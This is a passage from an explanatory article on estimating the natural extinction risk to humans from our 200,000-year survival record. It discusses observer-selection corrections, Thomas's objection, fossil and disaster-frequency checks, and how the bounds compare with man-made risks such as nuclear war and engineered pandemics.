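| Three extremely slow steps | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 9,400 |
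| Exactly 190,000 years | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 720 |
| Exactly 200,000 years | No bound | No bound |

(Snyder-Beattie and colleagues label the second and third rows with step rates that would mean average waits of 5,000 and 50,000 years, but the bounds they print fit waits of 20,000 and 200,000.)

The correction is small in the first three models because observers in a dangerous world would usually find that their species had a short past. Suppose the step to becoming observers takes a million years on average, but species typically die out after 1,000. About one species in 1,000 will take the step before it dies out. These species take it after about 1,000 years on average, because almost any species that needed much longer would have died out first. If there are two such steps, the average is about 2,000 years. Humans have survived for 200,000 years, so they don't look like lucky survivors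 of a very high extinction rate.

### When the wait is fixed

This reasoning fails if the wait is always the same length, because no species can then become an observer early. The adjusted likelihood is

e^(−μ(t − τ)),

so only the years after τ count as evidence. If observerhood always takes 190,000 years, humans have only 10,000 years of useful record, and an extinction rate of one in 10,000 is quite compatible with it. If observerhood takes the full 200,000 years, the likelihood is 1 at every rate, and survival provides no evidence at all.

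The second and third models can come close to this result. Early observers become rarer as the chance of the step rises more steeply or the number of steps grows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues looked for versions of these models in which a species with an extinction rate as high as their most cautious bound would typically take about 200,000 years to produce observers. In the multi-step model, they used 16 steps. In the rising-chance model, the chance had to climb so steeply that, of the species that produced observers, fewer than one in a trillion would do so within 10,000 years.

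They find this degree of certainty about late observers implausible, since most biological and cultural processes involve some luck. They also compare it with the luck that the fixed wait requires. At an extinction rate of one in 10,000 per year, a species has a one in 485 million chance of surviving for 200,000 years. (They give the figure as one in 200 million.) Anyone who accepts that our ancestors might have been that lucky should also consider that observers might appear unusually early.

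Suppose a species has even a one in a million chance of developing science within 10,000 years. At the same extinction rate, it has a 37 percent chance of surviving that long. Species that produced observers this early would then outnumber those that survived for 200,000 years by about 180 to 1, so a record as long as ours would again be strong evidence against such a high rate.

Their other evidence comes from archaeology. Symbolic art, ornaments and finely made blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but people in parts of Africa were making artwork and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago. If some communities made this transition more than 100,000 years before others, its timing was not fixed. The evidence is indirect, because making ornaments is very different from scientific work such as dating fossils, and no early community went on to develop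 science. But the fixed-wait model requires early science to be almost impossible, and a variation of 100,000 years in an earlier step makes that hard to believe.

### Thomas's objection

Thomas thinks Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need to correct their original analysis for the waiting time. Their adjusted likelihood takes it as given that humans became observers, and includes only the further evidence from a long record of survival. But a species is much more likely to become an observer if its extinction rate is low, so the fact that humans became observers is also evidence of a low rate.

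He therefore calculates the probability of everything we know in this model, which is that humans have lasted t years and became observers at some point during that time:

P(T ≥ t ≥ S | μ) = P(S ≤ t | T ≥ t, μ) × P(T ≥ t | μ).

The first factor on the right is the chance that a species becomes an observer within t years, given that it lasts that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that natural hazards don't affect how fast a species develops, so this factor is the same for every extinction rate and cancels in Bayes' theorem. The second factor is e^(−μt), the likelihood they started with. The bounds in the first row of the table therefore hold for every model of the waiting time.

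The two methods disagree most when the wait before a species can study the question is fixed at 200,000 years. Under the adjusted likelihood, annual extinction rates of one in 10,000 and one in 100 million fit our record equally well. Thomas takes into account that, at the higher rate, only one species in 485 million would survive that long, so his method favours the lower rate by about 484 million to one.

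As with vacuum decay, someone who accepts SSA but not SIA could defend a correction if many species in the universe shared the same unknown extinction rate. But a shared rate is a much less natural assumption for species on different planets than for vacuum decay, which follows the same laws of physics everywhere. Thomas's objection is therefore stronger here than against Tegmark and Bostrom.

Both sides agree that natural extinction is very unlikely in any given century. The correction for a single step always weakens the bounds by less than a factor of two. But if science always took about 200,000 years to develop, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have to give up their bounds, while Thomas would not.

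### Checks against other species and disasters

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compare their bounds with evidence that depends less on human survival. For example, if mammals like us typically had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going extinct each year, our long survival would look like luck.

The fossil record gives no sign of this. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year, which is nearly 40 times lower than their most cautious bound. Another fossil estimate, for mammals of the last 66 million years, is 0.4 per million. Studies that use genetic family trees give lower figures, such as 0.023 for mammals and 0.22 to 0.36 for primates, but other researchers have criticized that method.

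Our closest relatives seem to have died out somewhat faster than typical mammals. Hominins, which include humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, have a median species lifespan of about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for missing fossils. If the extinction rate is constant, these lifespans imply annual extinction risks of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. Competition from our ancestors may have driven some hominins extinct, which would not count as a natural risk to us.

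These figures easily fit the bounds based on 200,000 years. The bound of 1 in 870,000, based on two million years of *Homo*, is tighter, and the highest mammal estimate exceeds it. That estimate and the bound don't necessarily conflict, because a genus can outlive many of its species. This is another reason not to treat the two-million-year bound as safe for *Homo sapiens*.

The bounds would also be in doubt if disasters capable of killing everyone happened more often than they allow. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected estimates of how often such events occur:

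| Event | Average time between events |
|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years |
| Supervolcanic eruption of 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 or 1.1 million years (two estimates) |
| Flood basalt, a vast outpouring of lava | 32 million years |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years |
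| One of the five largest mass extinctions | More than 100 million years |
| Any of 18 known mass extinctions | 30 million years |

Only supervolcanoes come close to the bounds, and only on the higher estimate of their frequency. If one erupts every 17,000 years on average, humans have lived through about a dozen. The bound of 1 in 87,000 then implies that each eruption probably had less than a one in five chance of killing everyone.

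The Toba eruption, the most severe in the past two million years, may have been much less dangerous than that. Sediment from Lake Malawi shows no sign of a volcanic winter in East Africa at the time, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Most other great apes show no sharp fall in population around then either. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence can't rule out a severe but brief disaster, but it makes it less likely that humanity survived only by extraordinary luck.

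### Risks our ancestors did not face

The bounds don't apply to nuclear war, engineered diseases or other dangers that humans have created recently, because a 200,000-year record is evidence only about risks that were present for most of that time. If nuclear weapons had carried a one in 1,000 annual risk of extinction since 1945, humanity would still have had a 92 percent chance of reaching 2026, so our survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

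The same formula gives much weaker bounds for the nuclear age, which has lasted 81 years rather than 200,000. The "probable" bound on the annual risk is 1 in 35, and the "almost certain" bound is about 1 in 6. Humanity would have to survive many thousands of years with nuclear weapons before these bounds fell to those for natural risks.

New risks have no long record, so estimates of them depend mostly on judgement. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use President Kennedy's opinion that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was "somewhere between one out of three and even". If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. But 1962 was an exceptional year, and averaged over the years since 1945, the crisis adds only about 1 in 240,000 a year.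 This figure leaves out the risk in every other year.

*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports that Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 0.01 percent from natural diseases and 3 percent from engineered ones. (His definition includes disasters that permanently reduce humanity's potential as well as extinction.) The estimate for natural diseases is about one in a million a year, which is consistent with even the lowest of the natural bounds. The estimate for engineered diseases is about 1 in 3,300 a year, and we can't tell from humanity's record before genetic engineering whether it is too high.

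Some dangers are partly natural and partly man-made. Modern travel could spread a disease that would once have died out locally, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that the natural bounds are still useful in these cases, because they show how much modern conditions would have to increase the danger. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year must believe that modern life has made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous. The factor would be at least 870 using the bound from two million years of *Homo*.
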